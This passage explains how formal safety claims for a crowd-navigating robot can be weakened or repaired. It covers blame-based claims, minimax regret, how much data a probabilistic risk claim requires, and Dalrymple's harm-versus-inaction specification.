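The fallback also doesn't guarantee that the robot will finish its task. The cafeteria planner that always stopped in time worked in much the same way and got stuck in dense crowds. Trautman and colleagues noticed that people found a completely stopped robot hard to understand. Their cooperative robot turned in place while it looked for a way through, which showed people that it was trying to move. A fallback that includes such a signal may therefore let the robot finish more often, with no change to the safety proof.

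### Repairs that weaken the claim

Blame-based claims, like those of RSS, guarantee only that the machine will not cause a collision. Suppose the corridor robot may assume that people at least a metre away will see it and stop. It then needs only 2 empty metres, which it finds 14 percent of the time with one person per metre. But the proof would still be valid if the robot hit someone who was reading a message. Wu and colleagues used a similar rule in their game, blaming a collision on the robot that was closing in faster, so a robot standing still in a doorway is never to blame.

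Minimax regret compares each policy with the best choice the machine could have made if it had known what people would do. An invented example gives each result a cost that combines delay and harm:

| Policy | Cost if nobody steps out | Cost if someone does | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Creep forward | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| Cross at full speed | 0 | 60 | 30 |

A worst-case planner waits, because waiting never costs more than 30. Waiting has a regret of 30 if nobody steps out, since crossing would have cost nothing. Creeping forward is never more than 10 worse than the best choice, so minimax regret selects it and the robot moves. But this raises the worst possible cost to 35, and minimax regret alone doesn't limit harm. A designer can avoid this by using regret only to choose among policies that already meet the safety limit. The worst-case claim then still holds,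 but the robot still waits if waiting is the only such policy.

With a probabilistic claim, an engineer has to show that people are unlikely to reach the robot, rather than that nobody can. With one person per metre, an average of 9.6 people are close enough to reach the corridor robot's path. If each steps into it once in 1,000 crossings, the risk is about 1 percent per crossing. For the risk to fall below one in 10,000, each person must step into the path less than about once in 96,000 crossings. To support that rate with 95 percent confidence, an engineer would need records of about 288,000 independent encounters without a single such step, and the rate could change as people get used to the robot.

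Tests of probabilistic methods may also not include crowds dense enough to make robots freeze. *CoCoNav* (2026), which applies conformal methods to robot navigation, simulates 4 to 12 pedestrians in an area of 100 square metres, or at most 0.12 people per square metre. The cafeteria planner without cooperation was already unsafe in more than half of its runs at 0.3 people per square metre.

Measuring harm against doing nothing solves a different problem, which is that some harm happens whatever the system does. If 1 percent of a hospital's patients die regardless, no system can satisfy a specification that requires deaths to stay below one in 10,000. Dalrymple's specification avoids this by counting only victims who would have been unharmed if the AI controller had done nothing. The proof can still cover the worst case over people's behavior by requiring the probability of such harm to stay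 below the limit for every behavior in the admissible set. But the specification promises less, because it permits harm that would have happened anyway.

This repair does not help the corridor robot. A parked robot hurts nobody, so any harm the moving robot causes counts in full. Doing nothing always satisfies the specification, so the designer still has to check that some useful action does too.

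The result depends on what counts as doing nothing. For a car already moving at high speed, it might mean that nobody steers, which would make almost any action look safe by comparison. Unless the comparison starts before the machine first acted, a machine could also create a danger and then be judged safe for not making it worse. The designer must also decide whether lives saved can make up for lives lost. A car that swerves away from three people and hits a fourth reduces the total harm, but under Dalrymple's wording the harm to the fourth person still counts.

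Nobody can observe what the same people would have done without the machine, but a simulation can estimate it. *PopNavShift* (2026) tests three robot controllers in 312 encounters with eight simulated populations of pedestrians, and reruns each encounter without the robot. Because the pedestrians are simulated, a proof that relies on this comparison needs a sound model of how people behave both with and without the robot.
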